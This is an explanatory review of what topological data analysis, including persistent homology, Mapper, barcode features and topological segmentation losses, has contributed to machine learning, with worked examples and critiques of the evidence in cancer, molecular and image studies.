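# What applied topology has delivered for machine learning

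## What does topology measure in data, and what would count as a gain?

Topological data analysis is the branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of a data set, including how many separate pieces it has and whether it forms loops or surrounds empty space. Topology disregards lengths and angles, so a circle, an ellipse and the outline of a square count as the same shape. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (Chazal and Michel, 2017) traces the field to work on persistent homology by Herbert Edelsbrunner and colleagues in 2002 and by Afra Zomorodian and Gunnar Carlsson in 2005, and credits a 2009 survey by Carlsson with bringing it to a wider public. Applied topology also includes tools for checking consistency around cycles, such as sheaves, which attach linear maps to the edges of a graph, and Hodge decomposition, which splits pairwise comparisons into scores and cycles.

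A typical analysis starts with a finite set of points and a distance between them. The analyst builds a shape on top of the points, extracts a topological summary of that shape, and passes the summary on, often to a machine-learning model. Chazal and Michel wrote nine years ago that showing what topology adds to other features in this last step is "an important question", and it is still the right one to ask.

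### Complexes, holes and scale

A list of points has no interesting shape until someone joins the points that lie close together. Two joined points make an edge, three can span a filled triangle, four a solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. Each piece is called a simplex. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains every face of each of its members, so a complex that contains a triangle also contains its three edges and three corners. An ordinary graph is a complex that contains only points and edges.

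Homology counts the holes in a complex. H0 counts connected components, H1 counts unfilled loops, and H2 counts voids like the inside of a balloon. A circle has one component and one loop. A sphere has one component, one void and no unfilled loops, because any loop on its surface can shrink to a point. The surface of a doughnut has one component, one void and two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube.

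The counting is linear algebra. In the simplest version every coefficient is 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The boundary of an edge ab is a + b, and the boundary of a triangle abc is ab + bc + ca. A sum of edges is a cycle if its boundary is zero, which happens when every corner turns up an even number of times and cancels. Some cycles are themselves the boundary of filled triangles, and these go round no hole. H1 is what remains of the cycles after discounting them, and the same recipe works in every dimension k:

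$$H_k = \frac{\text{cycles of dimension } k}{\text{boundaries of simplices of dimension } k+1}$$

The dimension of this quotient space is the number of holes. Two loops that differ only by filled triangles count as one.

All of this requires deciding which points are close. Persistent homology tries every distance threshold instead of choosing one. The Vietoris-Rips complex at scale t contains every set of points whose pairwise distances are all at most t. At t = 0 it contains only the points themselves. As t grows, edges appear, and each triangle appears with its longest edge. Nothing disappears, so each complex contains all the earlier ones, and this nested family is the Vietoris-Rips filtration. Persistent homology tracks each hole through the family and records the scale at which it appears (its birth) and the scale at which it fills in or merges with another (its death). The barcode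 is the list of these birth-to-death intervals. A persistence diagram plots each interval as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other, so short intervals lie close to the diagonal.

The corners of a unit square are enough to show how the method works. Four of the six pairwise distances are 1 (the sides) and two are √2, about 1.41 (the diagonals).

| Scale t | Edges | Triangles | Components (H0) | Loops (H1) |
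|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ t < 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ t < √2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t ≥ √2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

At scale 1, all four sides appear. Any three of them connect the four corners, reducing four components to one, and the fourth closes a loop. At √2, both diagonals appear, along with all four triangles and the solid tetrahedron. The six edges form three independent cycles, but the triangles fill all three, so the loop disappears. The triangles also enclose a void, which the tetrahedron fills at the same scale. The H0 barcode therefore has three bars from 0 to 1 and one that never ends, and the H1 barcode has a single bar from 1 to √2. The number of bars covering a given scale is the number of components (H0) or loops (H1) at that scale, so at 1.2 there is one component and one loop.

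### What stability guarantees

Real measurements carry noise, and a summary that jumped at every small error would be useless. The stability theorem rules this out. In words: if two data sets nearly match, so do their barcodes. For Vietoris-Rips filtrations, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give it as

$$d_B(\mathrm{dgm}(X), \mathrm{dgm}(Y)) \le 2\, d_{GH}(X, Y)$$

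where dgm(X) is the persistence diagram of the data set X. On the left is the bottleneck distance. Pair off the bars of the two barcodes, allowing a bar without a good partner to pair with a bar of zero length. The cost of a pairing is the largest shift it requires in any birth or death, and the bottleneck distance is the cost of the cheapest pairing. On the right is the Gromov-Hausdorff distance: lay the two sets over each other as well as any common space permits, then measure how far the worst-placed point lies from the other set.

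The inequality holds because if no point moves by more than ε, no pairwise distance changes by more than 2ε, so every simplex present at scale t in one data set is present by scale t + 2ε in the other. For example, if each corner of the unit square moves by up to 0.05 in any direction, the loop must still be there, with a birth between 0.9 and 1.1 and a death between 1.31 and 1.51. Chazal and colleagues add that the bound is tight, so no factor smaller than 2 would work.

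A single badly placed point can still shorten or erase a loop. If a fifth point is added at the centre of the square, 0.71 from each corner, all four corners connect through it at scale 0.71. When the sides appear at scale 1, each immediately completes a triangle with the centre, so the loop never forms. Sampling the outline more densely doesn't solve the problem. A thousand points spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1 have a loop that lasts from scale 0.006 to about 1.73, but one extra point at the centre fills it at scale 1, shortening the bar by about 40%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because adding a point in the middle of an empty region is a large change in Gromov-Hausdorff distance. Chazal and Michel warn that distance-based methods "may fail completely" when there are outliers, and describe a substitute that averages a location's distance to its k nearest data points, which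 reduces the effect of a single outlier.

A long bar also doesn't prove that a loop means anything, because its length depends on the distance the analyst chose. Halving the unit on the square's horizontal axis turns the square into a 1 by 2 rectangle whose loop runs from 2 to 2.24. The bar shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24 even though the figure has grown and only the units have changed. Statisticians can draw a confidence band along the diagonal of the diagram and treat the points outside it as more than sampling noise, but this supports only the conclusion that the loop exists in the distribution behind the sample, under that distance. Chazal and Michel caution that, as far as they know, nobody had proved their bootstrap band valid in the setting of their own worked example on protein binding.

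Barcodes are harder to estimate for higher-dimensional data. For data that fill roughly b dimensions, the error of a barcode from n sampled points shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/b), and by a result that Chazal and Michel cite, no estimator can do much better. Ignoring constants, the error at 10,000 points is 0.03 when b is 2 and 0.50 when b is 10. That many points may therefore be enough to estimate the barcode of a surface quite well, but provide rather little information about the barcode of a cloud with ten degrees of freedom.

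During the first decade of the field, researchers read long bars as signal and short ones as noise. Adams and Moy (2021), in *Topology Applied to Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning has overturned this habit, because the short bars are often the ones that separate the classes. In one study they survey, on the branching arteries in human brains, the bars that best predicted age were of medium length, roughly the 21st to the 40th longest. In another, Peter Bubenik and colleagues sampled points from discs in spaces of different constant curvature, and the barcodes gave accurate estimates of the curvature. All such discs are topologically identical, so, as Adams and Moy point out, the differences between the barcodes must come from geometry, specifically from how distances are spread at small scales.

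That is a strength for anyone who wants a good general-purpose summary of local geometry, but it complicates every claim that topology helps. A classifier that improves when a barcode is added may have gained only information about distances and density that a simpler statistic would have supplied.

### The part that is a spanning tree

For H0, the simpler statistic is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects all the points of a data set. Joseph Kruskal's 1956 algorithm finds one by going through all pairs of points from nearest to farthest and keeping a pair only if it links two groups that are still separate. With n points, it keeps n − 1 pairs.

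The Vietoris-Rips filtration adds edges in this same order, and a component dies exactly when an edge links two groups that are still separate. So the finite H0 death times are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. Every H0 bar starts at 0, so these lengths give the whole H0 barcode except for the one bar that never ends. In the unit square, any three sides form a minimum spanning tree, with edge lengths 1, 1 and 1. *TopoSteer* (2026) notes that ties can change the tree but not the list of its edge lengths. Some papers, such as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026), use the radius of a ball around each point as the scale, so each death comes at half the edge length.

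*Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) describes this result as elementary and widely known, and includes a proof only for completeness. Using it doesn't require topology software. A few lines of code for a spanning tree are enough, and single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, gives the same numbers as its merge heights. The topology package Ripser itself runs Kruskal's algorithm for this step, according to *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019). So when a paper reports success with H0 features alone, the features that worked are a clustering statistic. That statistic may still be useful, but the evidence for topology as such has to come from loops and voids.

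### Turning a barcode into an input

Most learning algorithms take a fixed-length list of numbers as input, but barcodes differ in how many bars they have. Barcodes also may not have a unique average. Belchí and Statuto (2026), in *Persistence landscape velocity*, give an example with two barcodes, one with bars from 0 to 10 and from 2 to 12, the other with bars from 0 to 12 and from 2 to 10. These have two equally good averages. Pairing the bars that start together gives bars from 0 to 11 and from 2 to 11, and pairing the bars that end together gives bars from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 12.

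A persistence landscape gets round this by turning each bar from b to d into a tent-shaped function, which rises with slope 1 from b to the midpoint and falls back to zero at d. The first layer of the landscape is the height of the tallest tent at each scale, the second layer is the height of the second tallest, and so on:

$$\lambda_k(t) = k\text{-th largest value of } \max\{0, \min(t-b,\; d-t)\} \text{ over all bars}$$

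Sampling one of these functions on a grid gives a vector, and the functions can be averaged in the ordinary way. The square's loop becomes a single tent-shaped function that reaches its peak height of 0.21 at scale 1.21.

A persistence image places a small Gaussian bump on each point of the persistence diagram, adds up the bumps, and records the total on a grid of pixels. The blurring loses some detail. The complete landscape keeps all the detail in the diagram, but sampling it on a coarse grid loses some.

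### What loops cost

Computing H0 requires only pairwise distances. For 10,000 points there are about 50 million, which a laptop can handle. Detecting when a loop fills in also requires triangles, and 10,000 points form about 1.7 × 10^11 of them, which would take up 167 gigabytes at one byte each. Voids require tetrahedra, of which there are about 4 × 10^14. The standard algorithm arranges the simplices in a matrix and reduces it much as Gaussian elimination would. In the worst case, its running time grows as the cube of the number of simplices.

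Fast software avoids most of this work. Ripser never stores the matrix and recomputes its columns when it needs them. Bauer found that this saves time as well as memory, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer than redoing simple arithmetic. Ripser also exploits the fact that nearly all loops are filled in at the same scale at which they appear. In a benchmark set of 2,000 points, the computation paired 1,386,646 edges with triangles, and only 576 of those pairs gave a bar of nonzero length. When all pairwise distances differ, a quick local check identifies all the zero-length pairs. On a desktop computer, the version released in February 2020 computed the loops of that set in 2.4 seconds with 97 megabytes of memory, against 95 seconds and 8 gigabytes for a rival package. It also computed the loops and voids of 50,000 points on a torus in 117 seconds, but only with the scale capped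 at 0.15, which left out most of the simplices. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) presents a package that adapts the approach to graphics processors. These programs make computations on thousands of points routine, but they don't change how fast the number of triangles grows, and data with many points and no natural cap on the scale still take a lot of time and memory.

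The other way to reduce the computation is to use fewer points, for example by drawing many random subsamples, computing a landscape for each and averaging the results. A hundred subsamples of 500 points contain about 2 billion triangles in total, roughly one-eightieth of the number in the full set of 10,000 points, and the computer handles only 21 million at a time. Averaging also reduces the effect of outliers. In the example of the thousand points on a circle, nine out of ten subsamples of 100 points would miss the stray point at the centre. But subsampling lowers the resolution, so a loop too fine for 500 points to trace will not show up no matter how many subsamples the analyst draws.

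Landmarks are points that an analyst picks to represent the rest. If every data point lies within ε of a landmark, the stability theorem guarantees that the landmarks' barcode differs from the full one by at most 2ε in any birth or death. This guarantee is stronger than the one for random subsamples, but landmarks that cover every data point must cover the outliers too. The remaining points can contribute as witnesses. In one construction that Chazal and colleagues define, a group of landmarks forms a simplex at scale a once some witness lies within distance a of all of them.

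### Telling a gain from a coincidence

Chazal and Michel end their tutorial with a classifier that identifies three people by their walk. It takes eight-second stretches of acceleration data from a phone, turns each into 6,000 numbers using persistence landscapes, and feeds these to a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. It scores about 0.95, which the text calls an error but plainly means as accuracy. The example is fine as a software demonstration, but it is very weak evidence for topology because the tutorial doesn't compare it with any other method. The average and variance of each person's acceleration might have worked just as well. A matched baseline would test this by giving those simpler features the same data, the same tuning effort and a model of the same size.

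Matching can be subtle, because two measures meant to differ only in scale, local or global, may also differ in what they compare. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this mostly explained an earlier result about neural networks. In the earlier work, more capable models agreed more on which items are close neighbours, but their agreement on several global measures of similarity mostly vanished after correction for chance, which suggested that models converge locally and not globally. The local measure used only which items were neighbours, whereas the global ones depended on numerical distances or correlations. The 2026 paper introduced a global measure that also ignores distances, the share of minimum-spanning-tree edges that two models have in common. Agreement on this measure survived the correction and generally rose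 with model capacity. Requiring the distances to agree as well weakened the result at both the local and global scales.

The correction for chance used by You et al. is also worth copying. They shuffled which item in one model corresponded to which item in the other, then recomputed the best score over all pairs of layers, as they had for the real data. Anyone who searches over many layers or summaries and reports the best result will find something by chance, so a fair null has to include the search.

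Adding a topological component usually also adds parameters, computation and another round of tuning, any of which can raise a score. An ablation removes only the topological part. The experimenter might keep the rest of the system unchanged and shuffle the barcodes among the examples, or replace them with as many unrelated numbers. If the score does not drop, something other than topology was responsible for it.

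Testing on data unlike the training data also guards against mistaking accidental differences between sources for differences in shape. Barcodes depend on units, density and sample size. A cloud of n points has exactly n bars in H0, so the total length of the bars tends to rise with n. A classifier that seems to recognise a kind of text by its shape may therefore have learned only that documents from one source are longer. A held-out sample from the same sources will have the same difference in length, so the classifier will still score well on it, but data from a new source may not have that difference.

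Claims about the inside of a trained network should also distinguish whether a structure is present, whether the network uses it, and whether the network needs it. Suppose a network processes clock times, and its activations for the twelve hours lie on a ring. A long H1 bar is evidence that the ring is present, but no barcode can show that the network uses or needs it. To test whether the network uses the ring, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by moving the activation for three o'clock to the position for five o'clock and checking whether the answers change accordingly. To test whether the network needs the ring, the experimenter has to flatten it, disturbing as little else as possible, and check whether the network can still do the task. A network that holds a second copy of the hour elsewhere might use the ring when it is there but still do the task without it.

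## Where have topological features led to discoveries or better predictions?

Early work in applied topology treated a whole data set as one shape and tried to identify it. In 2008 Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues studied patches of 3 × 3 pixels from black-and-white photographs. As Adams and Moy recount, the most common patches lie along a circle. Each patch shades steadily from dark to light, and the direction of the shading rotates around the circle. The next most common patches add two more circles, one of horizontal patterns and one of vertical patterns, which include stripes. At a finer level of detail, the patches lie along a Klein bottle, a closed surface that has no inside and can't fit into three-dimensional space without passing through itself.

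Another early success was cyclo-octane, a molecule with a ring of eight carbon atoms that can bend into many positions. Each position is a point in 24-dimensional space, with three coordinates per carbon atom. The barcode of a million such points has long bars for one component, one loop and two voids. This agrees with a model by Shawn Martin and colleagues, in which the positions form a sphere glued to a Klein bottle along two circles. The barcode alone couldn't have identified that shape, because a circle touching two separate spheres would give the same counts.

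Most data sets have no such tidy global shape, and the field's larger claims, about patients and drugs, rest on other evidence.

### Mapper and the breast-cancer subgroup

Mapper, which Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Carlsson introduced in 2007, draws a data set as a graph instead of counting its holes. It works in four steps:

1. Pick a filter function, also called a lens, that gives every data point a number.
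2. Cover the range of that number with overlapping bins.
3. Within each bin, cluster the points by their distances in the original data, not by their filter values.
4. Draw a node for each cluster, and an edge between any two clusters that share a data point.

The edges exist only because the bins overlap. *A novel method for subgroup discovery in precision medicine* (Loughrey, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with filter values from 0 to 1 and four bins with a 20% overlap. Each bin is 5/17 long. The first runs from 0 to 5/17 and the second from 4/17 to 9/17, so any point with a filter value between 4/17 and 5/17 belongs to both.

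Suppose the data lie on a circle and the filter is height. The top and bottom bins each contain one arc, and the two middle bins each contain a left arc and a right arc. The graph therefore has six nodes joined in a ring, which recovers the loop. If the filter is instead the distance from the centre, every point has the same value, so all the points fall into one bin and the graph is a single node.

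Monica Nicolau, Arnold Levine and Carlsson made the method famous in 2011 with a study of gene activity in breast tumours. Science News' *Turning numbers into shapes offers potential medical benefits* puts the cohort at about 300 Dutch patients. A seminar paper by Lang Fuentes, *About the Mapper algorithm and its most famous application*, goes through the procedure. The team split each tumour's gene activity into a part that resembles healthy tissue and a remainder. They kept only the remainder, for the 262 genes that deviated significantly from the healthy state. The filter measured the size of that deviation:

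$$f_{p,k} = \left(\sum_i |g_i|^p\right)^{k/p}$$

where g_i is the deviation of gene i. The team computed this for every p from 1 to 5 and every k from 1 to 10. The graph in which Lang Fuentes points out the subgroup has p = 2 and k = 4.

One of that graph's three branches consists of ER-positive tumours, whose cells carry receptors for the hormone oestrogen. Within this branch, the team found a dense group with high activity of the gene c-MYB and low activity of inflammatory genes. Every patient in this group survived, with no recurrence. The team hadn't used survival to build the graph, which makes the finding much more credible. They also analysed the same data with average-linkage clustering, an ordinary method that merges groups by the average distance between their members. It scattered these tumours over several clusters. Lang Fuentes adds that other breast-cancer data sets have confirmed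 the group.

The comparison with clustering was rather uneven, however. It covered one clustering method, while Mapper had 50 filter settings to choose from, as well as the bins and the clustering threshold. Lang Fuentes remarks that many of these choices seem random and that the study doesn't explain them. Some of them shouldn't matter at all. Changing k, for instance, stretches the filter's scale without ever changing the order of the patients, yet it can still change the graph. With k = 4, a tumour that deviates half as much as the most extreme one gets a filter value one-sixteenth as large, so bins of equal width put far more patients into the lowest ones.

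A perfect survival record in a small group is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If none of 25 patients die, the true death rate could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Ordinary statistics had already found part of the result. Thorner, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *Potential Tumor Suppressor Role for the c-Myb Oncogene in Luminal Breast Cancer*, ranked 147 tumours from the Netherlands Cancer Institute by c-Myb activity and split them in half. Patients in the upper half had significantly better survival, and the same was true among the 84 with luminal tumours, which are typically ER-positive. The two Dutch cohorts may share patients, so this isn't necessarily an independent replication, but it shows that ranking on one gene was enough to reveal the link with survival. Mapper found a narrower group with better outcomes. Testing how much Mapper improves on the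 simpler ranking would require comparing its group with an equally small one picked by c-Myb activity alone.

Loughrey and colleagues automated the choice of settings in a search for subgroups with unusually many relapses among 1,429 ER-positive patients. Their program used random weighted sums of gene activities as filters and tried each one with 88 combinations of bin number and overlap. The search stopped at a filter with 222 genes, which gave a group of 39 patients. Their chance of staying free of relapse for ten years was 41%, against 65% for the other patients (p = 0.006). Four standard methods of compressing data, including principal component analysis and UMAP, produced no such group when used as filters. Loughrey and colleagues take this as a reason to search widely for a filter. But a group that appears under one random filter and under none of the four standard ones may be largely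 a product of that filter.

This group is different from the 2011 subgroup, whose patients did well. The team tested it in a second cohort of 790 patients. They kept the 222-gene filter, searched the 88 combinations again and chose the group with the strongest difference in survival, which had a p-value of 0.04. If the combinations were independent, chance would produce about four p-values below 0.05. They overlap heavily, and some may have given no group, so the proper correction is smaller than it would be for 88 independent tests, but even a small correction could raise the p-value above 0.05. In the article's table, *Hotspot detection results*, the survival probability is 54% for the group and 59% for the other patients, a gap of 5 points compared with 24 in the first cohort. The group has 30 patients in the table but 19 in the text.

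The second group did resemble the first in its gene activity, which is probably better evidence for the subgroup than the p-value. Mapper can suggest subgroups worth investigating, but confirming one requires new patients, and the analyst has to fix the settings, including the bins, in advance.

### Barcodes of molecules

Molecules suit persistent homology well because their atoms are already points with physically meaningful distances between them. Pun, Xia and Lee (2018) point out in *Persistent-Homology-based Machine Learning and its Applications* that even the short bars of a molecule have a physical meaning, such as the length of a bond or the size of a ring. In benzene, six carbon atoms form a regular hexagon with sides of 1.40 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the Vietoris-Rips filtration, the ring closes at scale 1.40 and fills in at 2.42, when atoms two places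 apart join up, so the bar records the size of the ring.

But a barcode that ignores the elements misses a lot of chemistry. Replacing one carbon atom in the ring with nitrogen turns benzene into pyridine but hardly changes the bar. Zixuan Cang and Guo-Wei Wei addressed this with element-specific persistent homology, which computes separate barcodes for chosen elements. Benzene's carbon barcode contains the bar from 1.40 to 2.42, while the five carbons in pyridine give no loop bar if the ring is an exact hexagon. This is because the gap left by the nitrogen closes at 2.42, the same scale at which triangles fill the ring.

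Cang and Wei turned these barcodes into input for a network, according to Pun and colleagues, by dividing the range of scales into equal steps and counting the bars present at each step. This gives one row of numbers per barcode. They stacked the rows for the different element-specific barcodes into a grid, which can go into a convolutional network, the type designed for images. Their 2017 system TopologyNet uses this approach.

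The strongest evidence for topological features comes from the D3R Grand Challenges, contests in which teams predict how drug candidates bind to proteins before the organisers release the measurements. Pun and colleagues report that models based on these features gave the best results in 10 of the 26 competitive tasks. Their survey isn't independent, because Xia, who co-wrote it, had published with Wei, whose group built the models. But a blind contest is a much harder test than a benchmark whose answers are already public.

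The contest ranks whole systems, which differ in their training data, their learning algorithms and the skill of the people who tuned them, so its results can't isolate the effect of the barcodes. A good matched baseline would give the same network a table of how many pairs of atoms of each kind, such as carbon with nitrogen, lie at each distance. The table contains elements and distances but no loops or voids. If the network predicted as well with the table as with the barcodes, the credit would belong to the separation by element, which is sensible chemistry rather than topology.

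The contest results also date from 2018 or earlier, so they don't show how barcodes compare with the molecular models of 2025 and 2026. Those models learn their own features from data. Given enough examples, a network that receives the elements and positions of the atoms can in principle learn to compute bond lengths and ring sizes. Barcodes are therefore most likely to help where measurements are scarce, and training a current model with and without them would test this.

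### Tests on shapes with known answers

With data from real molecules or patients, it is hard to tell which property a barcode reflects. Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, avoided this problem by sampling points from shapes with known properties. The tasks were to count holes, estimate curvature, and identify convex shapes, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the shape. They trained a support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, on the barcodes. They compared it with a support vector machine and fully connected neural networks trained on the matrix of pairwise distances, and with PointNet, a neural network designed for point clouds.

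| Task | Clouds | Points per cloud | Part of the barcode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holes (0, 1, 2, 4 or 9) | 1,000, with 80% for training | 1,000 | H1 | Barcodes beat all rivals |
| Curvature (from −2 to 2) | 1,010 for training, then 100 new curvature values | 500 | H0 and H1 | Barcodes beat all rivals |
| Convexity | 400 for training, 80 for testing | 5,000 | Second-longest H0 bar | Barcodes beat all rivals, except for a tie with PointNet on regular shapes |

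The hole-counting result looks like the clearest success for topology itself. The lengths of the ten longest H1 bars were enough for good accuracy, without tuning the topological settings. Barcodes also worked well with few training point clouds, where the competing methods did not, and they tolerated Gaussian noise and outliers. To limit the effect of outliers, the team used the average distance to several neighbours, as Chazal and Michel recommend.

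But the 1,000 clouds came from only 20 shapes, with 50 clouds each. Under an 80/20 split, practically every shape in the test set also appeared in training. A bar's length depends on the size of the hole, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the 20 shapes by the sizes of their holes without learning to count the holes. Testing on shapes absent from training would rule this out.

The competing methods also had disadvantages that have little to do with topology. A plain neural network given a distance matrix has to learn to ignore the order in which the points are listed, unless the matrix is sorted first, whereas a barcode doesn't depend on that order. Barcodes based on distances also stay the same when a point cloud is shifted or rotated. PointNet uses coordinates, and it did poorly when Turkeš and colleagues trained it on the original clouds and tested it on shifted or rotated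 ones. Training on shifted and rotated copies is the usual remedy and would probably have narrowed the gap.

For curvature, the team ran a version of Bubenik and colleagues' experiment with discs, which differ in geometry but not in topology. Accuracy fell when the support vector machine received only the ten longest bars, so the many short ones carried useful information. But the lengths of the H0 bars alone also worked well. These are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so good accuracy did not require information about loops or voids.

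Detecting convexity required a new filtration. Turkeš and colleagues draw a line through the shape and grow a tube around it, keeping only the part of the shape inside the tube. They proved that a shape is convex exactly when every line gives a single H0 bar. A tube is convex, so its overlap with a convex shape is also convex and therefore in one piece. If the shape isn't convex, it contains two points whose connecting segment leaves the shape. Along the line through those points, the shape starts out in at least two pieces, which gives at least two bars.

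In practice the team laid a 20 × 20 grid over each cloud, tried nine lines, took the second-longest bar for each and used the largest of the nine values to classify the shape. In this experiment the team also checked that the method wasn't just recognizing familiar shapes. They trained on regular figures, such as triangles and circles with their dented variants, and tested on random ones, then did the reverse. Barcodes performed best both times. The errors came from very slight dents and from dents that all nine lines missed. The team says this version would also miss small or off-centre holes.

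The convexity test is reasonable evidence that a barcode can capture a geometric property if the analyst picks the right filtration, but it is weaker evidence for choosing barcodes over other methods. A simple alternative would be to measure the fraction of its convex hull that a shape fills, which is 1 for convex shapes and lower for the rest. Turkeš and colleagues say they didn't set out to beat the best specialised method for each task. They were impressed that one general tool could handle all three.

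### Short bars and local geometry

The curvature result fits Adams and Moy's argument that short bars often matter as much as long ones. A square grid of points illustrates why. If the grid has 10 rows of 10 points, each one unit from its nearest neighbours, its barcode has 99 finite H0 bars, all from 0 to 1, and 81 H1 bars, all from 1 to 1.41, one for each small square. The grid as a whole has no hole, so the 81 loops together describe its spacing rather than its global shape. If the points shift slightly at random, the bars begin to differ from one another, and the amount of variation measures how irregular the grid has become.

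Adams and Moy describe a materials science study in which Francis Motta and colleagues used barcodes to measure the order in the nearly hexagonal patterns that form when ions bombard a solid surface. Their measures were the variance of the H0 bar lengths and the total length of the H1 bars. M. Ulmer and colleagues used barcodes that change over time to compare two models of how aphids move. The model in which aphids respond to their neighbours fitted the experimental data better than the one in which each moves independently. The distances between neighbouring aphids carry a lot of information about their behaviour, even though the swarm has no interesting global shape.

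Long bars alone can mislead. Leykam and Angelakis (2023), in *Topological data analysis and machine learning*, compare noisy points around a circle with noisy points along a spiral. The two clouds have the same long bars, although the circle is a closed loop and the spiral is a rolled-up strip. The short bars distinguish them, because those of the spiral all begin at about the same scale, the width of the gap between its inner and outer turns.

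Turkeš and colleagues go further and reject any fixed rule about bar length. In their convexity test, the second-longest bar was the useful one, even though every shape in the set had only one component. So an analyst can't safely discard bars of any length before knowing what the task requires.

Adams and Moy offer their view as a hypothesis and support it with selected examples, which can't establish how often short bars matter. If their hypothesis holds widely, many of the gains researchers have credited to topology come from local geometry. Those gains would still be real, but a fair test would compare topological features with other descriptions of local geometry, such as distances to nearest neighbours or the spread of all pairwise distances.

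Persistence is sometimes unnecessary. Leykam and Angelakis review early work on heated fluids, in which the contrast between hot and cold regions was so strong that counting components and loops at a single cutoff was enough. The researchers estimated how complex the flow was from how these counts varied with the size of the image. The result was similar to that of the standard method, which decomposes a matrix of correlations, and it took less computation.

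## Does training with a topological loss give better outputs?

The studies in the previous section computed barcodes from finished data. A topological loss uses barcodes during training. It measures the difference between the barcode of the network's current output and a target, and each training step adjusts the network to reduce that difference.

The main test case is image segmentation. A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to some structure, such as a blood vessel, and a cutoff, usually 0.5, turns the probabilities into a mask. The standard losses are cross-entropy, which penalises each pixel separately, and Dice, which measures overlap as twice the number of pixels that two masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes. Neither measures whether the vessel is in one piece. Suppose a vessel 5 pixels wide crosses a 100 × 100 pixel image, and the predicted mask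 is correct except for a cut one pixel long. The mask is right on 99.95% of pixels and has a Dice score of 0.995, but in a simulation of blood flow, the blood would stop at the cut.

### How a gradient reaches a barcode

In an image, the cutoff can replace the distance used for a point cloud. As the cutoff falls from 1 to 0, each pixel appears when the cutoff reaches its value, and then stays. Components and loops have births and deaths as before, except that births now have higher values than deaths. Each birth or death happens when a particular pixel appears and has the same value as that pixel, which makes the barcode differentiable.

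Take this image, in which the middle row should be one unbroken vessel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.1\\0.9&0.4&0.8\\0.1&0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Two pixels are joined if they share a side. The left pixel of the middle row starts a component at 0.9, and the right pixel starts another at 0.8. At 0.4 the central pixel links them, and the younger component dies. Every other pixel attaches to a pixel already present. The barcode therefore has one bar that never ends and another from b = 0.8 to d = 0.4. At a cutoff of 0.5, the vessel is in two pieces.

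The correct mask has a single component, so the second bar shouldn't exist. The loss is its squared distance from the nearest bar of zero length, which has both ends at (b + d)/2:

$$L = \left(b-\tfrac{b+d}{2}\right)^2+\left(d-\tfrac{b+d}{2}\right)^2=\tfrac{1}{2}(b-d)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=b-d, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d}=d-b$$

Here L is 0.08. Its gradient is 0.4 at the right pixel, −0.4 at the central pixel and zero at the other seven. Ordinary backpropagation carries this gradient into the network's weights. If the pixel values could move freely, a gradient step of size 0.5 would bring the right and central pixels to 0.6 and close the gap.

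If the two pixels had started at 0.6 and 0.2, they would have met at 0.4, below the cutoff. The mask would then have the correct number of components because the right-hand piece had vanished. *Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that is less prone to this failure. It adds a topological loss on loops to cross-entropy and treats each image patch as if it had a frame of foreground pixels. A vessel that crosses the patch then closes a loop with the frame, and if the vessel has a gap, the loop is born when the gap fills. The corresponding loop in the correct mask is born at 1, so the gradient pushes the gap pixel's value up.

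### Barcodes, skeletons and locations

Hu and colleagues tested their loss on six data sets of neurons, retinal vessels, roads and cracks. They measured the Betti error, which is the difference between the number of loops in the prediction and in the label (the mask that serves as the correct answer), averaged over random patches. The fairest comparison is with DIVE, an earlier network whose design theirs followed, and their Betti error was 57% to 87% lower. On CREMI, a set of electron-microscope images of neurons, it was 1.11, compared with 4.38 for DIVE. Pixel accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points lower. They also proved that a prediction with zero loss has the right number of loops, but this doesn't guarantee that a network will get the number right on new images.

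The method had two weaknesses. Computing barcodes was so slow that the team trained on patches of 65 × 65 pixels. The loss also paired predicted loops with labelled ones using only their birth and death values. *Topology-Preserving Image Segmentation with Spatial-Aware Persistent Feature Matching* (2024) points out that these values are the same for every loop in a black-and-white label, where all loops are born at 1 and die at 0. The loss could therefore pair a false loop in one corner with a missing loop in another, and training would then strengthen the false one.

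*Topologically Faithful Image Segmentation via Induced Matching of Persistence Barcodes* (Stucki, Paetzold and colleagues, 2023) introduced Betti matching, which takes location into account. It builds a third image that contains the foreground of both the prediction and the label. A predicted loop matches a labelled loop only if the two become the same loop in this combined image. The Betti-matching error counts the unmatched features. If a prediction has one false loop and misses one labelled loop, its Betti error is 0 because the totals agree, but its Betti-matching error is 2.

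The other main approach avoids homology during training. *clDice* (Shit, Paetzold and colleagues, 2020) thins each mask to its skeleton, a centre line one pixel wide. It computes the share of the predicted skeleton that lies inside the labelled mask and the share of the labelled skeleton that lies inside the predicted mask, then takes their harmonic mean. For training, it approximates the skeleton with repeated local minimum and maximum filters, which are differentiable. The loss added less than 10% to the running time in the paper's test. On aerial images of roads, one setting cut the error in the number of components from 0.49 to 0.31, with the Dice score unchanged at 76%.

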